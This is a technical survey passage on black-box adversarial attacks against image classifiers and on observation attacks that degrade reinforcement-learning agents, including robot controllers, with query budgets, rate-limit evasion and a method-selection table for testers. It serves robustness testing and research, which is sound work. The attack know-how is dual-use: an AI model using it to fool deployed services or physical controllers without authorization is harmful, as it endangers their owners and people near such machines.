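When an attacker sees only the network's labels, a small step from a correctly classified image almost never changes the answer. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore starts with a change that is far too large but fools the network, and then shrinks it. The starting point can be pure noise, or a photograph of the target class if the attacker wants a particular label. At each step, the attack first moves sideways, in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original image constant, and then slightly towards the original. It keeps the result if the label is still wrong and discards it otherwise. It also adjusts the length of the sideways moves so that about half of them keep the wrong label, as expected when the boundary between labels looks flat at that scale.

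The final changes were about as small as those of gradient attacks, but finding them on ResNet-50 took an average of 1.2 million queries. DeepFool, a white-box method, needed about 7 runs of the network and 37 gradient computations. Most of the 1.2 million queries were for refinement that few testers need. For one photograph, about 8,300 queries brought the typical change per pixel below two levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

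Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, using only the name each model returned. They made both models give wrong answers, though most images needed much larger changes than were needed to fool the research networks, and some showed slight visible noise. The attack also worked almost as well on a digit network trained with defensive distillation as on an undefended one. Defensive distillation had cut the success of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5% by making gradients vanish.

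The same reversal works on the two-input network. Suppose the system answers only "acceptable" or "not acceptable" but takes inputs outside the square. The point (2, 0) is not allowed as a counterexample, but it is unacceptable, so the search can start there. Repeatedly halving the segment between (0.2, 0.1) and (2, 0), always keeping one acceptable and one unacceptable end, reaches approximately (0.998, 0.056) on the ninth halving. This point is inside the square and has a margin of about −0.006. An attack may query disallowed inputs as long as its final input is allowed. If the system refused inputs outside the square, a label-only attack would first have to find the thin strip of failures by luck.

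Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turned this halving procedure into something an optimiser can work with. They define g(θ) as the distance from the original image x₀ to the nearest wrong label in the direction θ:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖ has a wrong label

The label jumps from right to wrong, but g usually changes smoothly as the direction turns. From (0.2, 0.1) in the two-input square, the failures begin at a distance of 0.795 in the direction (1, 0) and 0.994 in the direction (0.8, 0.6). The distance keeps shrinking as the direction turns from the second to the first. The attack therefore searches over directions. It measures g by halving, estimates the slope of g from 20 slightly altered directions, turns θ to reduce g, and repeats.

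On ImageNet with ResNet-50, this method reached an average Euclidean distance of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after about 123,000. On digits it matched the Boundary Attack's quality with roughly a third of the queries. It also broke gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no gradient even for an attacker who can see the whole model, with about 30,000 queries. Cheng and colleagues proved that when the boundary is smooth, the method converges to a point where g stops falling, but the distance there may not be the shortest.

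Each measurement of g still takes a series of queries. *Sign-OPT* (2019) replaces most of these series with a single query, which tests the altered direction at the current distance. If the network mislabels that input, the boundary is nearer in the new direction; otherwise it is farther. The attack can make progress using only the sign of this change. *ADBA* (2024) similarly compares two directions by trying both at the same distance. If only one of them fools the network, the attack keeps that direction without locating either boundary exactly.

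HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, estimates a gradient at the boundary itself. Each round has three steps:

1. Halve the segment between the current wrongly labelled image and the original until the attack is right next to the boundary.
2. Send many copies with small random changes, at first 100 per round. Add up the changes that give the wrong label and subtract those that give the right one. The total points roughly straight away from the region of the right label.
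3. Move in that direction, halving the length of the step until the result has the wrong label, and return to step 1.

The Boundary Attack throws away a proposal that lands on the wrong side. HopSkipJump uses it as evidence about where the boundary runs. The saving is largest when queries are scarce, as the median Euclidean distances on ImageNet's ResNet-50 show, with any wrong label counting as success:

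| Queries | Boundary Attack | Cheng and colleagues | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

A distance of 9.75 corresponds to about six levels per pixel on the scale of 0 to 255, and 0.84 to about half a level. Attacks that must produce a chosen label are much harder. HopSkipJump's median distance for these was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries, perhaps because it started from an arbitrary photograph of the target class and got stuck. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still divides label-only attacks into those that estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, as HopSkipJump does, and those that minimise the distance g.

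### Transfer from a substitute

A counterexample for one network often fools another. An attacker can therefore train a substitute network, use its gradients to find a counterexample, and send the target only that image. The search needs no queries to the target if the attacker has training data similar to the target's. Without such data, the attacker has to invent inputs and query the target for their labels to train the substitute. Brendel and colleagues noted in 2018 that training on invented inputs had worked for digits but that nobody had shown it to work for complex photographs.

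Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much less often adversarial examples fool the target than the substitute they were crafted on. They gave the substitute the same architecture as the target, which should favour transfer, and attacked it with two gradient methods, the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's.

| Target and goal | Transfer, fast gradient sign | Transfer, Carlini and Wagner | ZOO |
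|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, any wrong label | 40.6% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Digits, chosen label | 7.5% | 26.7% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 76.1% | 25.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 11.5% | 5.3% | 96.8% |

The simpler attack did better in three of the four rows, apparently because it made larger changes to the images. It could change each pixel by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. This adds much more noise than Carlini and Wagner's attack does, even though Chen and colleagues had set that attack to fool the substitute by a wide margin so that its images would transfer better.

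Transfer is least reliable when the attacker wants a particular label or has guessed the architecture wrongly. Defenders can also train against it by adding adversarial images made on several other networks to the training data. Brendel and colleagues describe a defence of this kind that held off nearly all the attacks in a 2017 competition. Attackers can, however, attack several substitutes at once, which in some settings has raised the transfer rate to nearly 100%.

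A transferred counterexample is as good as any other, because one query to the target confirms it. A failed transfer is very weak evidence of robustness, since the attack was lowering the margin of a different network. When some queries are available, the substitute can instead guide the search. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) takes its search directions from a substitute's gradients and uses the target's labels to stay close to the decision boundary.

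### Query costs in 2026

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, is the most recent comparison of score-based attacks and introduces a method called RIBA. RIBA keeps a mean and a spread for every value of the noise image and draws its next attempt from them. It also trains a very small second network on past queries to predict how well any given noise would work. After each query, RIBA trains this predictor 40 times and uses it to improve the means and spreads 120 times, so most of its learning needs no queries. It scores attempts with the logarithmic margin from ZOO. Without the logarithm, the average number of queries rose from 107 to 579.

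Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack and SimBA, an older random search that adds or subtracts one fixed pattern at a time. They counted any wrong label as a success, allowed up to 10,000 queries, and set ε to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet.

| Target | Attack | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | SimBA | 99.8% | 233 | 116 |
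| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

Square Attack's figures on Inception-v3 are close to those of 2019, so its original results hold up. Newer attacks have not improved on it much, since a few hundred queries were already enough against ordinary networks in 2019. On ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image in patches without convolutional filters, Square Attack's median query count is about three times as high as on Inception-v3. Krone and colleagues attribute this to the attack's opening stripes, which its inventors designed for convolutional networks. RIBA's advantage is on difficult images. On Inception-v3,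 it averaged 2,069 queries on the 5% of images that were hardest for it, while Square Attack averaged 2,779 on its own hardest 5%.

Networks trained on attacked images are harder to fool. On 100 images from CIFAR-10, RIBA fooled one of the leading robust classifiers on 18%, with a median of 414 queries. A white-box attack allowed 10,000 gradient steps also fooled the classifier on 18%.

Published query counts are not always comparable. Averages usually cover successful attacks only, so an attack that fails on difficult images appears to need fewer queries. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with a limit on the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA 651, but Square Attack failed on 7.1% of the images and SimBA on 35.5%. On the images where every method tested succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries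 and SimBA 647.

A fair comparison of attacks also has to count every image that the target processes as a query. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) presents RLAB, which trains an agent in advance to decide how many patches of an image to distort and how many to restore. At each step, RLAB first measures how distorting each patch would change the target's score. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 12,544 patches of the size used, so if every measurement counted as a query, a single step would exceed the stated budget of 3,500. The paper calls the measurement inexpensive because a graphics processor handles all the patches in parallel, which is true for someone who runs the model but not for someone who pays per image.

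### Choosing a method

The choice of attack depends first on what the system returns, and then on how many queries the tester can make per input. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020) is designed for systems that return only labels and for budgets below 1,000 queries. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the answers so far and uses it to pick the most promising next query. Like ZOO, it searches a reduced space.

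| The system returns | Queries per input | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|
| A margin or all scores, for a handful of inputs | Dozens | Symmetric differences on every input, from many starting points |
| All scores, for images | Hundreds to 10,000 | Square Attack, then RIBA where it fails |
| The top label and its score | Tens of thousands | The blending attack of Ilyas and colleagues |
| A label | Under 1,000 | Bayesian optimisation |
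| A label | 1,000 to 25,000 | HopSkipJump |
| Nothing before the final attempt | One or a few | Transfer from several substitutes |

The first row covers systems like ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, so a complete gradient takes only ten queries and ZOO's query-saving techniques are unnecessary. For images, symmetric differences are now hard to justify, since random search needs fewer queries and does not depend on accurate slopes. If the target adds randomness to its answers, differences over tiny steps mostly measure the noise, and the tester needs larger steps or repeated queries. The methods also work on an agent that reports scores for its possible actions, but changing one action does not show that the episode goes badly.

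A tester with a large budget usually does better by restarting from different points than by continuing one run. Ten runs of the Boundary Attack on one image settled into two different minima. In the two-input square, a slope-based attack that starts in the flat quarter never leaves it. A tester who has the weights can sensibly start with a gradient attack and use queries to check for gradient masking.

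### Rate limits and detection

Query counts don't show whether the owner of a deployed system would allow the queries, a limitation that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright raised themselves in 2019. Google's image service then allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, HopSkipJump's first 1,000 queries take about half a minute and the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million take 11 hours. A service could also treat a burst of nearly identical images, which these attacks send, as fraud. An attack that needs 400 queries may therefore fail against a service that blocks the account after 50.

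RIBA can also send 64 attempts in a single call. It then needs only 13 calls on average, but submits several times as many images in total as it would without batching. This helps the attacker if the limit applies to calls, but not if it applies to images.

Rate limits do not affect whether a universal claim about the classifier is true, so an owner testing such a claim can switch them off. If the claim is that an outsider cannot cause a failure, the rate limits and the detector of similar queries are part of the system under test. The tester should leave them on and count a blocked account as a failed attack. That test should also include transfer attacks, because an attacker who searches only on a substitute model sends the service a single image, and the detector has no other queries to compare it with.

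## Changing what an agent observes, one decision at a time

At any single step, a policy that chooses among a few actions works like a classifier whose labels are the actions, so attacks on image classifiers work on it with little change. In an observation attack, the attacker alters what the agent sees but not the true state, so the agent loses reward only if the false information leads it to choose worse actions. The simplest version treats each observation separately and tries to make the policy's preferred action less likely.

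### The first attacks on game-playing agents

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to policies for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The method needs a correct label, which a game does not supply, so they used the policy's top action, assuming that a well-trained policy usually chooses well.

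They attacked policies from three training algorithms. TRPO and A3C train a network that outputs action probabilities. DQN instead learns a Q-value for each action, the expected return from taking that action now and acting well afterwards, and always picks the action with the highest Q-value. This choice has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel rarely alters which Q-value is highest. To get a usable gradient, the attack converts the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the Q-value.

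Each policy saw the last four frames in greyscale, at 84 × 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. In many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the average return over ten episodes by half or more. A change of that size is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so rounding to whole levels would erase it. The attacker therefore has to alter the numbers that enter the network, not just the picture on the screen. DQN policies tended to be the most vulnerable.

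Concentrating the same total change in a few pixels did even more damage. With 28,224 input values and an ε of 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In Pong, such an attack drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent lost the point.

Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who did not have the agent's weights. One knew the training algorithm and architecture, and used them to train a separate policy and transfer perturbations from it. Another did not know the algorithm either. The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less, but even the second attacker lowered the agent's return significantly in most games, especially at larger ε.

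These results are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that policies share the weakness of classifiers, but a single gradient step is a weak search, so surviving it is only weak evidence that an agent is robust.

### Aiming at the value or at the action

Making the preferred action less likely ignores what the agent does instead. The critic attack addresses this with a critic, a network that estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after action a in state s. The attacker searches the perturbation set for the false observation ŝ that minimises

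Q(s, π(ŝ))

where π(ŝ) is the action the policy takes on seeing ŝ. The true state s stays in the first position because the world has not changed. An earlier version of the attack used ŝ in both positions, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, found the corrected form more successful.

The attack can fail if the critic is poorly trained, because the critic then points the search in the wrong direction. Some training algorithms never produce a suitable critic. PPO, a widely used algorithm, learns the value V(s) of a state but not the value of each action. Minimising V(ŝ) finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, but the agent may still respond with a sensible action.

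Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which needs no critic. It looks for the ŝ that maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the policy's action distributions at s and at ŝ. For a robot controller that outputs an average setting μᵢ for each motor, with a fixed spread σᵢ, the divergence is

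½ Σ (μᵢ(s) − μᵢ(ŝ))² / σᵢ²

Shifting a motor by 0.2 adds 2 to the divergence if its spread is 0.1, but only 0.125 if its spread is 0.4. The attack therefore favours shifts that are large compared with the policy's usual randomness. The divergence is at its minimum at ŝ = s, so its gradient is zero there, and the search adds random noise to get started.

A theorem in the same paper gives this objective some support. Let D be the largest change in action probabilities that any allowed observation can cause, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Even the optimal adversary, the observation attack that lowers a fixed policy's expected return as far as the perturbation set allows, can then reduce the value of a state by at most

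2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × D × the largest absolute reward

With γ at 0.99, the factor before D is about 19,800. Two returns can't differ by more than 200 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.01. The bound guarantees a small loss when the changes in action are small, but it guarantees nothing about the loss when they are large.

The third attack, Robust Sarsa (RS), trains a new critic for the finished policy. The tester runs the policy, records what happens and fits Q so that each value matches the reward received plus γ times the next value. A penalty discourages Q from jumping when the action changes slightly, since a jagged critic gives misleading gradients. The attack then follows this critic. Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on PPO agents that control simulated walking bodies, averaging returns over 50 episodes:

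| Body and ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, MAD did no better than noise, although it searched for the largest change in action. RS reduced the same agent's return by 80%, so a tester who had stopped at MAD would have wrongly called the agent robust. The critic attack, which had to rely on V here, was ineffective on two of the three bodies.

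### Choosing the moment

An attacker who wants to avoid detection may prefer to change only a few observations. An episode of L steps can be attacked at 2ᴸ different combinations of steps, too many to try. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) used a simple rule instead. At each step, they calculated the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions, and attacked only if it exceeded a threshold. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.85, while 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 give a gap of 0.05. The rule assumes that a well-trained agent has strong preferences only when the choice matters.

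Their Pong example shows both cases. At step 25 the ball was far from the paddle, and a perturbation had no effect on the reward. At step 84 the ball was close and the agent strongly preferred to move up, but a perturbation made it move down and miss the ball. The attack used Carlini and Wagner's optimisation method to push the agent towards its least preferred action. Over five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking every step.

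Lin and colleagues also chained single-step attacks to lure an agent to a chosen state. A video-prediction network forecasts the frame that would follow each of 2,000 candidate action sequences, and the attacker samples repeatedly, favoring sequences predicted to end closest to the target. The attacker perturbs the observation so that the agent takes the first action in the best sequence, and then the attacker plans again. For targets less than 40 steps away, this succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies make the future hard to predict. The targets were states that a random sequence of actions had reached, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could steer an agent into a particular disaster.

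He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, measured these older attacks again on the game Breakout, alongside AAT, their own attack. AAT trains a network to choose each perturbation in light of earlier observations, actions and perturbations. The figures are average returns over ten runs:

| Attack | DQN, with weights | DQN, via a substitute | PPO, with weights | PPO, via a substitute |
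|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 356 | 427 | 427 |
| Fast gradient sign | 34 | 118 | 41 | 130 |
| Timed | 58 | 68 | 44 | 69 |
| AAT | 7 | 28 | 7 | 20 |

The fast gradient sign method still removes about 90% of the return when the attacker has the weights. It becomes much weaker when transferred to an agent whose weights the attacker lacks, while the timed attack weakens less. If a claim allows a change at every step, a tester does not need to choose which steps to attack. Timing matters when the claim limits the number of altered observations or includes a detector.

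### Attacking a policy without its weights

A tester who can query a policy but cannot inspect its internals can train a copy and use it to compute attacks. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recorded the Q-values that a target policy returned, trained a second network to reproduce them, and applied the fast gradient sign method to that network. On TORCS, a driving simulator, the resulting perturbations lowered the target's reward more than perturbations computed on a separately trained policy did.

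Xiao and colleagues also estimated gradients by finite differences, which takes two queries per pixel, as ZOO does on classifiers. A full estimate for an 84 × 84 image takes 14,112 queries. To reduce this, they estimated the slope at a random sample of pixels, then repeatedly sampled the neighbours of pixels with steep slopes, since steep slopes tend to cluster. Ten rounds took about 1,200 queries per image and a hundred rounds about 6,000. The damage was similar to that of the full method.

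Even 1,200 queries per frame are too many for an attack on a moving vehicle. But successive frames look alike, so one perturbation may work on many of them. The attacker averages the estimated gradients over some early frames, computes a single perturbation and adds it to every later frame. It helps to use only the 20% of early frames in which Q-values vary most across actions, a selection similar to Lin's timing rule. With 60 early frames, this takes 12 gradient estimates at 6,000 queries each, or about 72,000 queries, compared with roughly 847,000 for full estimates on all 60. Ten early frames were enough in Pong but too few in TORCS, where 60 worked reasonably well.

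Xiao and colleagues judged which attacks could keep up with a running agent:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Fast enough to run live |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Weights | Yes |
| Carlini and Wagner's optimisation | Weights | No |
| Transfer | The training environment | Yes |
| Imitation | Queries | Yes |
| Finite differences on every frame | Queries | No |
| Finite differences on early frames, reused | Queries | Yes |

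An attack's speed matters little in a simulator that pauses while the attack is computed. Querying the agent is a bigger obstacle, because during an episode it receives one observation per step and acts on it. To try several observations at one step, the tester needs a copy of the policy or an interface that returns its outputs without carrying out the actions.

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, attacked agents without querying them. They watched 500 episodes and trained a network to predict the agent's next action from its past observations and actions. The predictions were right 93% of the time on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, 86% on Space Invaders and 97% on Pong. Perturbations computed on this predictor transferred to the real agent, but their effect faded as an attack went on. This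 is probably because the predictor was trained only on situations that an agent reaches when it is not under attack, and a successful attack leads the agent into different ones.

Recordings can also be used to attack a physical machine. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with recordings of safe driving or flying, 20 episodes for each simulated controller, and trains three models: a substitute policy, a predictor of the next observation, and a score for how far a state departs from the recorded ones. Training the substitute and the score also requires practice in a matching environment. At each step, the attack searches for the perturbation that would make the substitute's action lead to the highest-scoring next observation, then applies it to the real controller's observation.

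On a small robot driving round an indoor track, this attack forced the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot stayed on the track in all 5 runs with random noise within the same limit, and in all 20 runs without an attack. The attack altered the compressed numbers that an image encoder passes to the policy, along with the measured speed and turning rate. The experiment therefore shows what someone with access to the robot's software could do. Fan and colleagues did not try to fool the camera itself.

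### Noise, seeds and return

Random noise is the first baseline for an attack, because an agent that fails under noise has a simpler problem than vulnerability to attack. Zhao and colleagues criticised earlier work for omitting this comparison. On Cartpole, their gradient-based perturbations changed more of the agents' actions than Gaussian noise of the same size, but in all three games they lowered the score barely more than the noise did. The robot and Hopper results show that the difference is not this small for every attack.

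The noise has to match the attack in strength. A gradient-sign attack moves every input by the full ε, while noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has about 58% of the attack's Euclidean length. Choosing +ε or −ε at random for each input gives a fairer baseline. In simulation, Fan and colleagues used both kinds of noise, and their attack beat both in 12 of 15 combinations of task and ε. Noise did better in the other three.

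Returns vary widely between episodes, so the tester should fix the random seeds and run the same starting situations with the attack, with noise and with neither. Fan and colleagues used 50 seeded episodes per condition in simulation and recorded their demonstrations on different seeds, so that the attack was not tuned to the episodes used to test it. If the claim is about a training method rather than one agent, the tester needs to train several agents. Zhang and colleagues repeated training at least 15 times for this reason. The tester should also use a program to check that every perturbed observation lies in the perturbation set, as *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) requires of its attacks.

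The share of changed actions helps explain why an attack failed, but it can't replace the return. The return can also mislead if the claim is about safety. In one of Fan and colleagues' drone tasks, raising ε increased the average return from 829 to 964, but it also increased the average safety cost, which counts steps outside a corridor or above a speed limit, from 9 to 256 per episode. The total safety cost can mislead as well, because an early crash leaves fewer steps in which to break a rule. In another drone task, larger perturbations ended 94% of episodes early and lowered the total cost even though violations per step increased. A tester should therefore report return, violations per step and early endings together.

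### A changed action and its price

All these attacks share the difficulty that the effect of a changed action on the total reward depends on what happens afterwards. Many changed actions don't lower the reward, because the agent corrects them a step later or had several equally good options. Wu and colleagues describe one method for addressing this, which estimates how much each input feature contributes to the total reward and perturbs the most influential ones.

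An attack is harder to catch when its effect is delayed. In what they call a time-bomb attack, Zhao and colleagues perturbed a single frame to change the agent's action several steps later, and left every frame in between clean. With large pixel changes of up to 0.3, the attack often worked on Space Invaders and less often on Pong. The agent's detour in the meantime often did little harm to its score. The experiment measured changed actions rather than disasters, and any detour is likely to change some later actions, so it shows that delayed effects are possible but not how damaging they can be.

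A perfect critic would account for delayed effects, but only those that occur if the agent sees correctly from the next step on. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork with three routes. If it sees correctly for the rest of the trip, its return is 100 on the main road, 99 on a cliff path and 90 on a detour. The critic attack steers it onto the detour, where further attacks achieve nothing, so the robot loses 10. On the cliff path, one more false observation would send it over the edge, for a return of 0. The cliff path is therefore the most damaging first move, even though the critic's value for it is only 1 below the main road's.

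## Computing the worst observation attack over a whole episode

A single-step attack gets the value of the cliff path wrong because it scores each action as if the agent will see correctly from then on. A smaller example shows how to correct this. An agent makes two decisions, and rewards are not discounted. Action a gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state worth 10, while action b gives no reward and leads to a state worth 5. In the state after a, a false observation makes the agent choose badly, which changes the 10 to −10. False observations have no effect in the state after b. Without an attack, the agent takes a and collects 2 + 10 = 12.

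The critic assigns 12 to a and 5 to b, so the critic attack makes the agent take b. The return falls to 5, and further attacks cannot lower it. An attacker who leaves the first observation unchanged and attacks in the second state lowers the return to 2 − 10 = −8.

Working backwards finds the better attack. With an attacker present, the state after a is worth −10 and the state after b is worth 5, so the total is −8 if the agent takes a and 5 if it takes b. The attacker wants the agent to take a, which the agent does anyway.

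### The attacker's decision problem

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues generalized this backward calculation. They started from the usual model of an agent's environment, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which p(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. Their state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) adds a perturbation set B(s), which contains the states that an adversary ν may show the agent when the true state is s. The adversary picks one of them, ν(s). The agent applies its policy π to ν(s) to choose an action, but the next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state s.

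Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when π stays fixed and the attacker does as much damage as possible from then on. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′. The false observation ŝ appears only in the policy, because the attack changes what the agent does and not how the environment responds. The V(s′) in the brackets is the value with the attacker still present, whereas the critic attack uses the value without one.

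Since V appears on both sides, a program has to solve the equation by repetition. It can start with V = 0 everywhere, compute the right-hand side for every state, and use the results as the new V, repeating until the values stop changing. Zhang and colleagues proved that this converges to the correct values. If every estimate is within d of the truth, the next round brings them all within γd, because averaging over next states cannot enlarge the largest error, taking a minimum cannot enlarge it either, and the discount multiplies it by γ. With γ at 0.99, an initial error of 100 falls below 0.01 after about 917 rounds.

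The equation has the same form as the one for an optimal policy, with a minimum in place of a maximum. The attacker therefore faces a reinforcement learning problem in which the agent is part of the environment:

- The state is the true state s.
- The action is the false observation ŝ.
- The next state is s′ with probability Σ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a), summed over the agent's actions.
- The reward is the agent's reward with its sign reversed. Showing a state outside B(s) brings a penalty so large that an optimal attacker never does it.

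Standard results about MDPs then apply to the attacker. Some adversary that needs neither randomness nor memory is optimal from every starting state. *Optimal Attack And Defense For Reinforcement Learning* adds that standard methods can plan an optimal attack in polynomial time, or learn one from a polynomial number of samples. If the agent has memory, the attacker's state must include what the agent remembers.

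### Why no policy need be best everywhere

The agent's side of the problem is harder. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. Zhang and colleagues showed with a three-state example that this fails under attack. The states form a ring, and the agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns a reward of 1 for moving from state 1 or staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a total discounted reward of 100.

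| Policy | Value under attack from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row is perfect without an attacker, earning 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the attacker can always show a state for which the policy chooses the wrong action. The same happens to every deterministic policy that stays in some states and moves on in others. The only other deterministic policies are "always stay" and "always move on", and from state 1 both do worse than the coin toss, so an agent may have to randomise.

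The example also has no policy that is best in every state. To match "always stay" from states 2 and 3, a policy must always stay when it sees either one. The attacker can then show state 2 to an agent in state 1, and the agent stays there forever and earns nothing, although choosing by coin toss would have earned it 50. A designer who wants the most robust policy must first decide which starting states matter.

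Both results concern policies that act only on the current observation, and memory can help. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained an agent to cross a grid to a target while avoiding traps. The agent stored its values in an exact table rather than a neural network. An attacker who could only replace the agent's observed position with a neighbouring cell still made it walk into a trap repeatedly, so the weakness lay in the policy itself. Against a fixed attacker, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which each observation is only indirect evidence of the true state and the history adds information. A solver for such problems produced a policy with eight memory states that earned a nearly perfect return against the same attacker, though a new attacker trained against that policy might do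 better.

### Training the adversary

Computing V for every state is practical for a small grid but not for a walking robot, whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network as the adversary in 2021, while keeping the agent's weights frozen:

1. The adversary reads the true state s and outputs a change Δ.
2. The program clips s + Δ so that it lies in B(s), and passes the result to the agent.
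3. The agent acts, the simulator returns a reward r and the next state s′, and the program stores s, Δ, −r and s′.
4. After a batch of steps, PPO updates the adversary's weights to increase its own return.

Training the adversary requires no gradients from the agent, but it does require access to the true state and many episodes. The outcome depends on settings such as the learning rate, so they trained 100 to 200 adversaries for each agent and reported the most damaging one. They put "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network may fall short of the true optimum.

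Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already set out to compute optimal attacks instead of adapting heuristics from image classification. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, treats the two projects as concurrent work on the same principle of giving the adversary the opposite of the agent's reward. It also notes that almost all the computation is in training the adversary, since each perturbation afterwards takes a single pass through the adversary's network.

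Images make that training much harder, because the adversary has to choose a value for every pixel, or 28,224 values per step in an Atari game. Russo and Proutiere reduced the image to a few features before training the adversary, which requires someone who knows which features matter. Sun, Zheng and colleagues avoided this in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) by splitting the task in two. In their method, PA-AD, a network called the director learns which way to push the agent's action, and a gradient search called the actor finds the perturbation that pushes it furthest in that direction. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director has few options to choose from. If the agent always takes its highest-scoring action, the director picks a target action, and the actor raises that action's score above the others. For a robot, the director outputs motor settings, and the actor looks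 for the observation that brings the agent's settings closest to them.

Splitting the adversary into a director and an actor does not exclude the best attack. Observations affect the return only through the agent's actions, so the attacker needs to consider only which action probabilities it can cause. Suppose two actions lead to returns of 10 and 0 under continued attack, and the agent takes the better one with probability 0.8, for an expected return of 8. Shifting 0.1 of probability to the worse action lowers this to 7, and shifting 0.3 lowers it to 5. If a shift in some direction lowers the return, a larger shift in the same direction lowers it at least as much, so there is always an optimal attack that shifts the probabilities as far as possible in its direction. Sun and colleagues used this to prove that an optimal director, paired with an actor that solves its own problem exactly, gives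 an optimal adversary. In practice both are approximate, and the actor needs the agent's weights.

They tested PA-AD on the PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues had attacked. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, with "Learned" standing for the adversary of Zhang and colleagues:

| Body and ε | No attack | Noise | MAD | RS | Learned | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
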